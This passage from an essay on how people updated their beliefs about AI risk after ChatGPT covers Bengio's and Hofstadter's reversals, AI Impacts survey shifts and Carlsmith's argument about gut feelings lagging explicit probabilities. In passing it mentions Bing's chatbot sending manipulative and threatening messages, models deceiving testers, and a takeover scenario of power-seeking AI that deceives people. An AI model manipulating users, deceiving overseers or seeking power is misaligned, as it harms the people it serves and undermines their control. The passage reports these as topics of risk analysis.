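Yoshua Bengio, who shared the award with Hinton, published a fuller account than anyone else of how his mind changed. He writes in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he used to think human-level AI was "decades to centuries" away. In 2023 he estimated 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

Bengio first looked for ChatGPT's mistakes and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by its mastery of language, which he had not expected at all. GPT-4 then showed progress in deliberate reasoning. He had thought current methods lacked this ability, had spent years trying to add it, and had argued in his papers that it needed further ingredients. But as far as he could tell, the design had not fundamentally changed, and the gains had come from more computing power and from more or better data,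 as the scaling hypothesis had predicted. The new models therefore gave him evidence against his own view.

Suppose he had previously given human-level AI within 20 years a 10% chance. He now gave it at least 90%, which is at least a ninefold increase, so his earlier beliefs implied at most an 11% chance of seeing the evidence that changed his mind. This fits how surprised he said he was.

Bengio's opinion of the danger changed for different reasons. By the end of 2019, he had read a draft of *Human Compatible*, a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about losing control of advanced AI. Bengio says he understood the arguments intellectually but had not digested what they meant for him, and went on "somehow looking the other way". He had set the risk aside partly because it seemed so distant. When it came to seem closer, he read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew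 how to make a powerful AI agent controllable, which had also been true in 2019.

Bengio writes in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he would really like someone to convince him there is no need to worry, which suggests he wasn't looking for reasons for alarm.

### Hofstadter and Caplan, who had doubted the technology

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had been a prominent critic of language models. In June 2022 he published foolish answers GPT-3 had given to nonsensical questions, as evidence that it had no understanding. A year later he said in an interview that the progress had surprised him and that he felt something like the terror of an approaching tsunami. He thought AI might soon eclipse people, and found it conceivable, though not clear, that it would end humanity.

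His reasons included the speed of progress and his surprise that deep thinking could come out of a network in which signals travel in only one direction. (A language model also reads back each word it has written, so the information does loop in a way.) GPT-3 already had this design in 2020, but he did not believe then that it was thinking. In 2014, years before ChatGPT, he had told a room of Google engineers that he was terrified, mainly because human creativity might turn out to be easy to imitate. The newer models made that prospect look much closer.

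Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, wrote down his view before the evidence changed. In January 2023 he gave ChatGPT his latest midterm exam in labour economics, and it scored 31 out of 100, a D. In *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*, he took this as support for his suspicion that AI enthusiasts show off only the best output. Matthew Barnett, a researcher on AI trends, then bet him $500 at even odds that an AI would get an A on at least five of six of Caplan's exams by the end of January 2029. Caplan added that AI fandom looked to him like "mass hysteria".

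About two months later, GPT-4 took the same midterm and scored 73, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. In Bet On It's *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan first attributed the score to his blog post having entered the training data. Friends assured him that it hadn't, so he tried an exam from a new course, and GPT-4 got the top mark. He accepted the result without reservation in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*.

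He followed the rule by letting a bad result count against AI and a good one count for it, and he checked the obvious alternative explanation. But he read too much into a single score from a technology that was improving quickly. Scaling results were a reason to expect the next model to score above 31, though not to expect a 73. The bet concerned only what AI could do, so it would be wrong to count him among those who feared catastrophe more than the evidence justified.

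### Researchers before and after ChatGPT

These four men drew attention because their reversals were dramatic. The best evidence of ordinary researchers' opinions comes from AI Impacts, which ran nearly the same survey before and after ChatGPT's release.

AI Impacts wrote to about 4,300 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences, and received 738 responses between 12 June and 3 August 2022, according to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). In October 2023 it wrote to authors from six venues, including those two, and received 2,778 responses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports these results and defines high-level machine intelligence as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

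| Question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Year with a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2029 | 2027 |
| Year with a 50% chance of it | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, median | 5% | 5% |
| The same, mean | 14% | 9% |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, median | 5% | 5% |
| The same, mean | 15.7% | 16.2% |
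| Inability to control AI causes it, median | 10% | 10% |
| The same, mean | 20.5% | 19.4% |

The median predicted arrival date moved 13 years earlier in fourteen months. It had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, even though the scaling papers and GPT-3 came out in that period. One possible explanation is that researchers ignored published results until ChatGPT was released. Alexander's comparison of the 2016 and 2022 answers about 32 specific tasks is further evidence for this. The typical predicted date had moved three years later, and the date for the high-school history essay had moved from 2023 to 2025, when the event was only months away.

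But the survey dates are not very reliable. People gave a date about seventy years later when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks, though the two questions describe almost the same thing. In 2023, respondents who were asked to name a year for each probability expected high-level machine intelligence in 17 years, while those asked to name a probability for each year expected it in 34. Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) points out that the published dates also depend on how analysts fit and average the answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. The 13-year shift is more trustworthy than either date, because the surveys used the same wording and the shift appeared in both questions.

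Between 2022 and 2023, the predicted dates for specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, while the date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. The two shifts are consistent because most of the tasks already had dates around 2027. The wait for high-level machine intelligence shrank by a little over a third, from 38 years in 2022 to 24 in 2023. If a five-year wait shrinks in the same proportion, the predicted date moves from 2027 to about 2026.

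None of the three median estimates for disaster moved. The mean for "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, its 2016 level. The mean on the more direct extinction question rose by half a point, with a margin of error of about four points either way. Some individuals may have gone from 1% to 10%, but the average researcher clearly did not. Researchers did not become much more impressed by the theoretical argument either. In 2022, 58% called Russell's version of the problem, in which a machine pursues exactly what it was told to rather than what people want, very important or among the most important in the field, compared with 54% in 2023.

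Two facts count against the idea that worried people were more likely to answer in both years. The invitations did not mention risk, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that respondents who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everybody else. The second fact also suggests that for many people 5% was a quick guess. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that the least familiar were the least concerned. The median could have stayed at 5% because few respondents had thought carefully about their answer.

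Researchers could have kept their answer at 5% and still seen more danger within their own lifetimes, because the extinction questions in both surveys set no deadline. Suppose a researcher gives a 5% chance of extinction if high-level machine intelligence arrives, and takes her dates from the table, with the probability rising evenly between the 10% and 50% years. In 2022 she gave it a 33% chance of arriving by 2047, so her credence in extinction from a system built by then was about 1.7%. In 2023 she gave it a 50% chance, which put her credence at 2.5%. It should have risen by about half, solely because the expected dates moved earlier.

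### What a move from 1% to 10% implies

Someone who in 2020 gave a system like ChatGPT a 50% chance of existing by 2023 could, under the ceiling on updates, at most double her credence in AI doom on seeing it. Someone who gave it a 5% chance could multiply her credence by up to twenty. The table applies this ceiling to a person whose credence rose from 1% to 10%.

| Probability she gave such a system | Highest level she could reach from 1% | Factor that other evidence must supply to reach 10% |
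|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25% | 8 |
| 50% | 2% | 5 |
| 25% | 4% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 10% | none |
| 5% | 20% | none |

If the chatbot alone raised her probability of doom from 1% to 10%, she had given such a chatbot at most a 10% chance of appearing overall, and at most about a 9% chance in worlds not headed for doom. The 9% seems strangely low, since a fluent chatbot is compatible with a good future, but it makes more sense if AI never got very far in most of those worlds.

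Suppose someone thought there was a 10% chance that deep learning would lead to advanced AI this century, and a 10% chance of doom if it did, so her probability of doom was 1%. She thought a fluent chatbot by 2023 was 60% likely if deep learning would lead to advanced AI, and 5% likely if it would stall. Her overall probability for the chatbot was therefore 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 5% = 10.5%. When the chatbot appeared, her credence that deep learning would lead to advanced AI rose to 57%, and her credence in doom rose to 5.7%. Her worry grew almost sixfold, which was coherent even though she hadn't changed her mind about how dangerous advanced AI would be.

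A reader who had accepted the scaling results could not have followed this route. If she already gave advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving this century and doom a 1% chance, she must have given doom only a 2% chance if advanced AI arrived. Becoming certain that it would arrive would therefore raise her estimate of doom no higher than 2%. To reach 10%, she had to learn something about how dangerous advanced AI would be.

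Many people said they had thought something like ChatGPT unlikely, and there is a partial record of what AI researchers expected. According to Alexander, judges credited ChatGPT with five tasks from the AI Impacts list. In summer 2022, researchers had expected these tasks to take between four and ten years, and had given at least four of the five less than a 10% chance of being achieved so soon. On paper, probabilities that low would have allowed them to raise their credence in some hypothesis more than tenfold. They changed their forecast dates but not their estimates of doom. However, there is reason to distrust the low probabilities, because some of the answers reflected inattention more than belief. The same researchers predicted that AI would reach championship level at poker in 2027, when it had already done so in 2019.

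### Evidence that could supply the rest

A person who had given the chatbot a 50% chance needs a further factor of five, which must come from evidence she would have given at most a 20% chance even after learning that the chatbot was coming.

GPT-4's exam results may have been hard to foresee, since someone who had just watched ChatGPT get a D might well have put the chance of an A within three months at 20% or less. But the results are mainly evidence about what AI can do and when, so they give someone who already expected advanced AI little reason to become more alarmed.

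The behaviour of experts is more direct evidence of danger. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems, and more than 27,000 people had signed it by the time Brown wrote about Hinton. In May many leading researchers signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Suppose she would have given public reversals by people of Hinton's and Bengio's standing a 10% chance overall, and a 30% chance if AI really was headed for catastrophe. Their reversals should then triple her credence in catastrophe. Since the chatbot at most doubled it, the two together take her from 1% to at most 6%.

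She should avoid counting the same evidence twice. Hinton and Bengio were reacting to PaLM, ChatGPT and GPT-4. If she has already updated on what those models can do, the two men's alarm should move her only to the extent that they understand something she doesn't. She must also count the experts who saw the same models and stayed calm, among them Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. And if she is willing to defer to experts, she had a reason to be at 5% back in 2016, when that was already the researchers' median.

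Hinton's departure from Google is weaker evidence of alarm than the headlines suggested. Fortune (2023) reported that he had resigned specifically to share his concerns, but he told Lazarus that his reasons were complicated. At 75 he found technical work harder, he wanted to praise Google credibly, and he disliked the self-censorship of working for any organisation.

The race between companies was new in early 2023, and nobody could have predicted it from a scaling law. In Hinton's account, Google had long held back its chatbots, but it could do so only while it was ahead. Once Microsoft had ChatGPT's technology, Google had to release a chatbot of its own. People who had counted on careful companies to hold back dangerous systems learned from this that competition could override that caution, while people who had always expected a race learned much less.

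### For whom the charge holds

Hofstadter and Caplan had doubted that the technology would get this far. They were sincerely surprised, and conservation of expected evidence allows a surprised person to make a large update. One can fault them for giving too little weight to results published in 2020, but a person can make that kind of mistake about the world and still have coherent beliefs. The same goes for the many people who had never heard of scaling laws. The researchers in the surveys didn't, on average, raise their estimates of doom, so they can't be faulted for raising them too much.

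The charge does hold for a narrower group of people who had accepted the scaling results, expected something like ChatGPT, and given doom a low probability, but who multiplied that probability several times after trying the chatbot, with no other new evidence to cite. Carlsmith has described his own gut reaction in roughly these terms. Nobody has counted how many people fit this description. The surveys did not ask the same people twice, and hardly anyone wrote down probabilities for both ChatGPT and doom before November 2022.

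Hinton and Bengio could have foreseen part of their alarm. They now expect human-level AI sooner because AI gained abilities that both had expected to take much longer. But their new fear of losing control of it rests largely on arguments that people had been making for years, and in Bengio's case on a book he had read and understood by 2019. The earlier dates explain why the danger became more urgent to Bengio, but not why he hadn't already thought that human-level AI would be hard to control whenever it came.

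## The 2023 argument that gut feelings lagged behind explicit beliefs

Unlike most people who grew more worried about AI in early 2023, Joe Carlsmith had expected much of what worried him. That May he published *Predictable updating about AI risk*, an essay about his own reactions. Its argument relies on the distinction between explicit beliefs, which people would state on reflection, and gut-level beliefs, which show in their feelings, expectations and habits. Carlsmith had accounted for the scaling results in his explicit beliefs years before, but his gut-level beliefs changed only when he tried the new models.

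### A danger he accepted but did not feel

Carlsmith first heard about the risk from AI at a picnic in 2013, and laughed. After more conversations and after reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he thought the argument was strong enough to take seriously, but it still felt abstract. He could picture burned cities when he thought about nuclear war and hazmat suits when he thought about engineered diseases, but he had no picture for AI. One night at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre where he later worked, he asked somebody how to imagine an AI killing them, and the person answered "whirling knives".

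Many of the people Carlsmith met who worked on the subject were, like him, convinced by the argument but not frightened. At the time he took this as a reason for doubt, because a feeling can reflect something a person knows but can't put into words, and can protect them from clever but wrong arguments. He still believes that anyone who claims a belief without feeling it or acting on it should stop and wonder why, but he now gives his own lack of fear less weight.

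He changed his mind partly by thinking about war and death. A young man leaving for the front may agree that the trenches will be horrible and that he will probably see friends die, and still be unprepared for either. People know they will die, yet learning from a medical scan that they have only a few months left can change how they see their whole lives. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, makes the same point with the Second World War, which was abstract in 1935 because it hadn't happened yet.

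These examples show that a person can fail to feel something that is certain or very likely. They don't show how often calm is mistaken, because Carlsmith chose cases in which the bad thing happened. People have also rightly stayed calm about many predicted disasters that never came.

### Noticing your non-confusion

Carlsmith expected language models to improve fast. He had never thought that they learn only shallow patterns, and he had no particular reason to expect the scaling curves to bend. Yet when he first played with one of the latest models, he felt a jolt of surprise and sensed that this was the "real deal".

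He had felt this way before. Some part of him had once failed to imagine that people could talk to a sufficiently smart AI. He had used Siri, Apple's voice assistant, but it didn't seem to count. His expectations changed when he spoke aloud to a somewhat better system and it answered in a human-sounding voice. If someone had asked him beforehand whether this would happen, he might well have said yes.

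Carlsmith's friend Trevor Levin suggested calling this "noticing your non-confusion". The phrase reverses advice popular among Yudkowsky's readers, to notice when events don't fit your explanation of the world. The events that surprised Carlsmith did fit his explanation, and his surprise showed him that he had the right explanation but hadn't been using it.

Carlsmith's clearest example concerns the argument that we may be living in a computer simulation, rather than catastrophe. *Generative Agents*, a paper published in April 2023, described 25 characters run by a language model in a small world resembling The Sims. The researchers gave one character the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party, and over two simulated days the characters passed on invitations, asked one another out and arrived together. Carlsmith had spent some of the previous year on the simulation argument, which he took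 seriously on reflection and otherwise forgot about. When he saw the picture at the front of the paper, he felt himself start to believe the argument.

But Carlsmith had learned almost nothing from the paper. Months earlier, a friend had remarked that intelligent agents would soon be living in simulations, and Carlsmith hadn't doubted it. He says he would have put a very high probability on seeing something like this paper. If that probability was 95%, seeing the paper could have raised a 20% credence in living in a simulation to 21% at most. The only differences he could find between these agents and older game-playing programs were that the agents were smarter, cuter and more like people.

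The case is strong because he remembers a conversation from before the paper came out. He has no comparable record for language models. He expected them to improve "fast", but he gives no test scores or dates, and a person who expects fast progress can still reasonably be surprised by its speed. So some of what he felt when he tried the new models may have been an ordinary response to new information.

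Other events in early 2023 also matched the long-standing predictions of people worried about AI. Microsoft's chief executive announced a race, and the company's new Bing chatbot sent users manipulative and threatening messages. A few years earlier, Carlsmith and a colleague had built a simple model of AI timelines in which the world at some point "wakes up" to AI, and he thinks they would have recognised 2023 as that point. He adds that some pessimists were pleasantly surprised by how much the public sympathised with their concerns. He accepts that his growing worry might have been a proper response to this evidence, but he suspects that he had "just been messing up".

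### The GPT-6 example

Carlsmith uses invented numbers to show how such a mistake would work. A person is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a distant future model, will be "scary smart", whatever she means by that. If it is, she will put AI doom at 50%. If it isn't, she will put it at 10%. Her credence today should be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

Now suppose somebody asks her for a number today, while GPT-6 is still far off. She may consult her feelings, find little fear there, and say 10% without considering the two cases separately. Or she may consider them and still be unable to feel the frightening one. She reasons that a scary smart GPT-6 would mean that advanced AI is coming sooner, so she raises doom a little in that case, to 20%, and leaves it at 10% in the other. Her overall credence is then

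0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%.

Her 18% is consistent with the theorem because it is the correct average of the two conditional credences she stated. But 20% is a poor prediction of what she will think when the model arrives. If she expects to be at 50% by then, she must either raise her present number or say that her later self will be wrong. The Reflection principle favours raising it if she trusts her later self. Given her current 18% and her 80% credence that GPT-6 will be scary smart, seeing such a model could raise her to at most 22.5%.

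A bet shows the inconsistency. Someone offers her $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if doom occurs, and the sale goes through only if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart. She thinks doom is 20% likely in that case, so she values the ticket at $20 and gladly agrees to sell. When GPT-6 arrives and is scary smart, she is frightened and raises her probability of doom to 50%. She now values the ticket at $50, which is $20 more than she sold it for.

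So far she has lost money only by her own later estimate. A buyer who knew how she would react could make the loss certain. If GPT-6 is scary smart, he offers to sell the ticket back for $45, and she accepts because she now thinks it is worth $50. She has then lost $15 whether or not doom follows. To make sure she also loses if GPT-6 isn't scary smart, he sells her a second ticket at the start, which pays $10 if it is. She pays $8, a fair price at 80%. If GPT-6 is scary smart, she gains $2 on the second ticket, which reduces her total loss to $13. If it isn't, she loses the $8.

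Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Nobody could collect on a real bet about the end of the world, as Carlsmith acknowledges, so the example only tests consistency. It shows that her two selves disagree predictably, but not which of them is wrong, because she could avoid the loss by refusing either trade.

### What his 5% implied

Carlsmith believes he made this mistake in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy. He broke the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

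| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what gaining power would achieve | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
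| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great harm, such as a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Soon after publishing, he noticed that this implied about an 8% chance of doom once the necessary systems are developed, since he gave them a 65% chance of being developed and 5/65 is about 8%. He was therefore predicting that if he one day faced machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would feel 92% sure that everything would be fine. He expected to be very scared instead, "more than 8% scared".

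The 92% is slightly too high, because the first premise concerns only whether such systems are possible and affordable. If actually building them also depends on the second premise, the chance of doom once they exist is about 10%, and his implied confidence in safety falls to 90%.

A larger problem is that fear doesn't translate into a percentage. Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers carries a 17% chance of death, and hardly anyone would be calm about playing even at 8%. A person can be right to be very scared of an 8% chance that humanity loses control of its future. So Carlsmith's prediction that he will be terrified doesn't by itself show that 8% is too low. He also has to predict the probability he would give when terrified, which is harder.

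Readers had questioned the 5% estimate before he did. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that introduced the report, one reader pointed out that 5% means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed to him "an awful lot of confidence". The reader argued that if the claim is true, careful study should not leave a person 94% or 95% sure that it is false. He also accepted the reply that a claim with many uncertain parts can deserve a low probability however long one studies it.

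Carlsmith answered that he held his numbers lightly and that his low and high estimates were 0.1% and 40%. If his best guess was really 5%, he should have thought it at most 12.5% likely (5/40) that further evidence and thought would ever bring him to 40%.

By May 2022 he had added a note raising the estimate to more than 10%. Expecting advanced AI sooner could not alone account for the increase. Even if he had become certain that the systems in the first premise would be feasible by 2070, the other five probabilities would have given an estimate of about 8%. He must have raised at least one of those five, so he had come to think that such systems would be more dangerous or that people were more likely to build them.

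The note came six months before ChatGPT, so his explicit estimate had at least doubled before the release that is supposed to have frightened people. He explains the change mainly by saying that he reconsidered what the old number implied. His gut reaction to the newer models came afterwards. By conservation of expected evidence, he should have thought in 2021 that he had at most an even chance of ever doubling his estimate. He asks whether he had received evidence strong enough to justify the change, and answers that he may have, or that he may simply have been wrong in 2021.

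### Whether to trust the later self

Carlsmith gives two reasons for deferring to his future self. The first is that his future self will have more data, which is a good reason and the one the Reflection principle relies on. The second is that being close to something helps a person grasp what it is. Carlsmith writes that he trusts the soldier to know what a casualty means, even though a journalist may have the accurate count of the dead.

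The second reason is weaker, because in his own example the journalist is the one who knows how many people die. The soldier understands better how bad a death is, and he may rightly care more about preventing one, but he isn't better at estimating how many people will die. Similarly, the patient with the scan learns to value her remaining time, although she always knew that she would die. Both examples support the view that people at a distance care too little, but not that they give too low a probability.

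Closeness can still improve a probability estimate if the person hadn't understood what she was estimating. Someone who hears "superintelligence" and vaguely pictures a better search engine will give doom a low probability, which may be reasonable for a better search engine. When she later pictures millions of systems that can outplan her, she is considering a different hypothesis. This is probably the best case for Carlsmith's advice, and she can follow it before the systems exist.

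He also gives the counterexample of a person with a flying phobia, who knows that she will think a crash far more likely once she is in the air. She shouldn't raise her estimate now to match, because she expects the later estimate to be wrong. As in the GPT-6 example, someone could make money by trading with her on the ground and again on the plane, but here the right remedy is for her to stop trading on the plane.

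The person in the GPT-6 example could split the weight between her later reaction of 50% and her present judgement of 20%. If the later reaction gets weight t, her credence in doom, given that GPT-6 is scary smart, is 20% + 30% × t. With equal weights it is 35%, and her overall credence today is 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 10% = 30%. She should refuse to sell the ticket for $30 if she gives the later reaction more than a third of the weight. Even moderate trust in her future fear should move her overall credence well above 18%.

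How much someone should trust a gut fear of AI depends on what causes it. Learning that a model has deceived its testers gives them new evidence, but seeing a model speak through a charming human face may only make AI feel more vivid. Carlsmith applies this distinction to whether AI systems are conscious. He expects future systems to use lifelike human avatars and to argue for their own sentience as well as a person could. Anyone who can foresee this should not change their mind much about AI consciousness when it happens.

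People can also react too little when an AI milestone they once feared arrives, and Carlsmith lists several reasons why. The machine may have reached it in a way that proves less than they expected, as when computers beat people at chess. They may have imagined a stranger world, and find it hard to believe that the frightening thing has come while they sit in their usual flat with their usual back pain. People also get used to things quickly. Carlsmith accepts that if his future self sees advanced AI and is less afraid, this should reassure him as much as greater fear should alarm him.

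### Day-to-day swings and old numbers

Carlsmith's own worry varies. On some days he can't see how things could go well. On others he recalls the whole argument, in which AI systems patiently seek power, deceive people and then rise up together, and finds it oddly specific.

Large changes don't violate the rule if they average out. He imagines somebody who expects to be at 10% on doom, on average, if GPT-6 is scary smart. She might still have a 5% chance of jumping to 99% and a 5% chance of dropping to almost zero. In the remaining cases her credence would have to average about 5.6%. But moods that change several times a week are unlikely to follow the evidence this closely. Grace suggested to him that they may instead change because a person can hold only part of her evidence in mind at once, and different parts come to mind on different days.

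If Grace is right, the evening after someone first tries a new chatbot is a bad time to ask for their probability of doom, because the experience reminds them of the reasons for alarm but not the reasons against it. Averaging their answers over several weeks would be better and would probably show a smaller change.

Carlsmith is also wary of treating every stated probability as a considered belief. He imagines someone demanding that a woman give the probability that the next president will be a potato. She says one in 10^50, then corrects this to one in 10^40. Under conservation of expected evidence, she should have thought such a change almost impossible, so the questioner calls her a bad Bayesian. But she had only made up two very small numbers under pressure, and neither came from a set of beliefs she held.

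Carlsmith applies this to one of the most confident skeptics, the philosopher David Thorstad, who put the risk from AI at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Someone who rises from that estimate to 1% because GPT-6 is impressive must have given such a model at most a one in 50,000 chance. Few people who have seen a scaling curve could call it that unlikely. But Thorstad also doubted that estimating such risks makes good methodological sense, so his figure is weak evidence of what he believed. Carlsmith suspects this doubt is the larger disagreement.

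Carlsmith's arithmetic works better against people who say what would change their minds. Suppose someone puts the probability of doom below 0.1% because no leading journal has published the argument for it. If she thinks such a paper has a 10% chance of appearing in the next few years, and that it would raise her estimate to 1%, that possibility alone contributes 0.1 percentage points, so her estimate should already be at least 0.1%.

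Carlsmith also warns against the opposite mistake, which is to keep a new estimate close to an old one so that the old one looks less foolish. If someone once said 0.00002% and now finds 20% convincing, she shouldn't settle on something lower for that reason, because the earlier number may just have been bad. He advises saying "oops" and moving to the best current estimate, and he gives the same advice to people who were nearly certain of doom and now see reasons for hope. He thinks embarrassment and loyalty to a group hold people back more than respect for their old probabilities does.

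This advice fits the theorem, which limits what a person should expect before she sees the evidence. If her estimate then changes by a surprisingly large amount, either the evidence was unusual or her starting estimate was poor. The size of the change is no reason to stay near a poor estimate.

### Belief and alief

Philosophers and psychologists have studied several possible causes of a gap like Carlsmith's between gut feelings and explicit beliefs. The closest match is Tamar Gendler's distinction between belief and "alief", from her 2008 article *Alief and Belief*. An alief is an automatic response that joins a mental picture, a feeling and a readiness to act. Visitors to the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon believe it will hold them, but many still tremble and edge back. Gendler also draws on experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin, in which people watched sugar being poured into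 two bottles and labelled the bottles themselves. They were then reluctant to use sugar from the bottle they had labelled as cyanide.

Of the research considered here, this bears most directly on a gap inside one person, since each case involves someone who believes one thing and responds as if another were true. It also helps identify when the gap is a mistake. Conservation of expected evidence applies to credences, and an alief isn't a credence. If Carlsmith's fear grew in 2023 while his considered probability of doom stayed the same, he broke no rule of probability. He would have broken one only if he had used his feelings to choose the probability, as the person in the GPT-6 example does.

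Gendler's examples don't support Carlsmith's case for trusting reactions up close. The visitor trembling on the glass is reacting up close, and her fear is misplaced. Carlsmith had the opposite problem, since he lacked a fear he thought he should have. Gut feelings and explicit beliefs can disagree, but Gendler's distinction between them doesn't settle which is right.

### Underestimating exponential growth

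People are bad at extrapolating exponential growth by intuition. In experiments from 1975, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed participants exponential growth as a series of numbers or a graph and asked them to estimate a later value. Often two-thirds of the participants gave estimates below a tenth of the correct value. Neither explaining exponential growth to them beforehand nor everyday experience with it improved their estimates.

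Computing power for AI has grown this way, at about 3.6-fold a year according to the figure used in the comparison with Cotra's forecast. Suppose a person watches it rise from 1 to 3.6 and then to 13, and assumes it will keep growing each year by the same amount as in the last year. She expects it to reach about 60 five years later, but the true figure is more than 7,800.

But her error is much smaller for the quality of the models. By Kaplan's law, loss falls only 11% for each tenfold increase in computing power, so an estimate of computing power that is too low by a factor of about 130 makes her estimate of the loss too high by only 28%. A difference of that size can still separate a model that fails at a task from one that succeeds, as GPT-3's addition scores showed.

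Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants gave explicit numerical estimates that were wrong, and the experiments didn't show that they also held a more accurate belief. The results fit Carlsmith's case only if a person uses the formula when asked for a forecast but otherwise pictures the future with untrained intuition. That is plausible for someone who had read the scaling papers, but the experiments didn't test it. They also concern how fast something grows, so at most they would explain why gut feelings lagged on what AI can do and when, not on how dangerous it is.

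### Weak and strong signals

More recent experiments compare people's updates with the correct ones. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, the economists Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) start from the idea that people usually know which way a piece of news should move them, but not how far. If people are unsure how strong the news is, they will treat its strength as near average, so they will move too far on weak evidence and not far enough on strong evidence.

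In the first experiment, a computer chose between two decks of cards with equal probability. The green deck might contain mostly spades, for example, and the purple deck mostly diamonds, in mirror-image proportions. Each of 500 participants saw the suit of one card and gave the probability that it came from each deck, over 12 rounds with different decks. The correct probability for the deck with more of that suit was the suit's share of that deck, which ranged from 50.5% to 95.3%. The decks held 337 or 1,665 cards so that participants couldn't easily work out the answer. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of a $100 bonus.

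Augenblick and colleagues measured the strength S of a card by the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio and found that people on average treated it as 0.88 × S^0.76. The table converts this formula back into probabilities.

| Correct answer | Answer implied by the formula | Strength people gave the card, relative to its true strength |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 51.1% | 2.2 times |
| 55% | 56.5% | 1.3 times |
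| 64% | 64% | the same |
| 80% | 75.5% | 0.8 times |
| 95% | 88% | 0.7 times |

Earlier experiments mostly found that people update too little. But they almost never used a card or ball that should move a person from 50% to less than 60%, so they missed the range in which people update too much.

The pattern appeared again in less artificial settings. Another 500 participants, all basketball fans, estimated a team's chance of winning as a game went on. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, when one basket means little, and underreacted in the fourth. In betting on about 260,000 sporting events, and in options on the American stock market over roughly 20 years, prices moved too much when the outcome was far off, and generally too little or by about the right amount when it was near.

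These results suggest an explanation of the alarm after ChatGPT that doesn't treat gut feelings as separate from explicit beliefs. The scaling papers were strong evidence that language models would improve, so readers may have updated too little in 2020. For someone who already expected a fluent chatbot, ChatGPT was weak evidence about danger, so she may have updated too much in 2022. Someone who misjudged the strength of both pieces of evidence in this way would look as if her feelings had lagged behind her beliefs.

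However, the measured effect is too small to explain much. In the earlier example, a person had largely expected the chatbot, so her probability of doom should rise only from 5% to 5.9% when it appears. If she misjudges the evidence as much as the average participant did, it will rise to 6.3%. No error measured in the experiments would take her to 20%. The error is larger with strong evidence. A reader who started at 50% on continued progress, and should have gone to 95% after the scaling results, would have stopped at about 88%.

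An earlier version of the paper with the same title, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2023), includes a result that may matter more for AI. Participants who saw three cards at once gave too little weight to the number of cards. Evidence for scaling came as a series of results, each confirming the last, and a person who judges the series by a typical result will underrate the evidence as a whole. When participants could buy cards, they also bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones.

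Participants gave all these answers as explicit probabilities, and nobody asked them what they felt. The closest thing to a comparison of intuition and reflection is a short test of whether people check an appealing wrong answer before giving it. Participants who did worse on this test overreacted more to weak cards and underreacted more to strong ones. That result compares different people, whereas Carlsmith's claim is about two beliefs in one person.

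Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) found in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* that participants underreacted when they judged which hidden state of the world had produced the evidence, but overreacted when they used the same kind of evidence to forecast what would happen next. Someone who does both can update too little on whether scaling works and too much on what the next model will do, and so hold two inconsistent explicit beliefs.

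People may also react more strongly to evidence that stands out. In *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024) propose that people first reduce a complicated situation to its most noticeable features and then process those features imprecisely. Their model predicts overreaction in complex environments. A conversation with a chatbot is far more noticeable than a line on a logarithmic chart, so the model would help explain why the chatbot had the greater effect on people who had seen both.

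Social pressure is another possible cause, though none of these experiments involves it. One AI safety researcher recalled giving about a 20% chance in 2016 to what later became the scaling hypothesis, while still expecting advanced AI after 2035. Academic colleagues disapproved of even that much confidence, which probably made it harder to "viscerally feel" what the 20% implied and delayed a move to full-time safety work. The researcher also admitted not having thought long enough to make these beliefs consistent, so some of the lag was in the explicit beliefs themselves.

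## When repeated updates in one direction are not a mistake

Carlsmith suspected that his growing worry was a mistake, but a person's credence can rise repeatedly in a direction she foresaw without any fault in her reasoning. Philosophers and economists have described several ways this can happen. Some allow only a small rise. Others show how a person could reasonably misjudge the pace of AI progress, but do little to justify a sudden fear of AI.

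### A small risk that depends on a likely event

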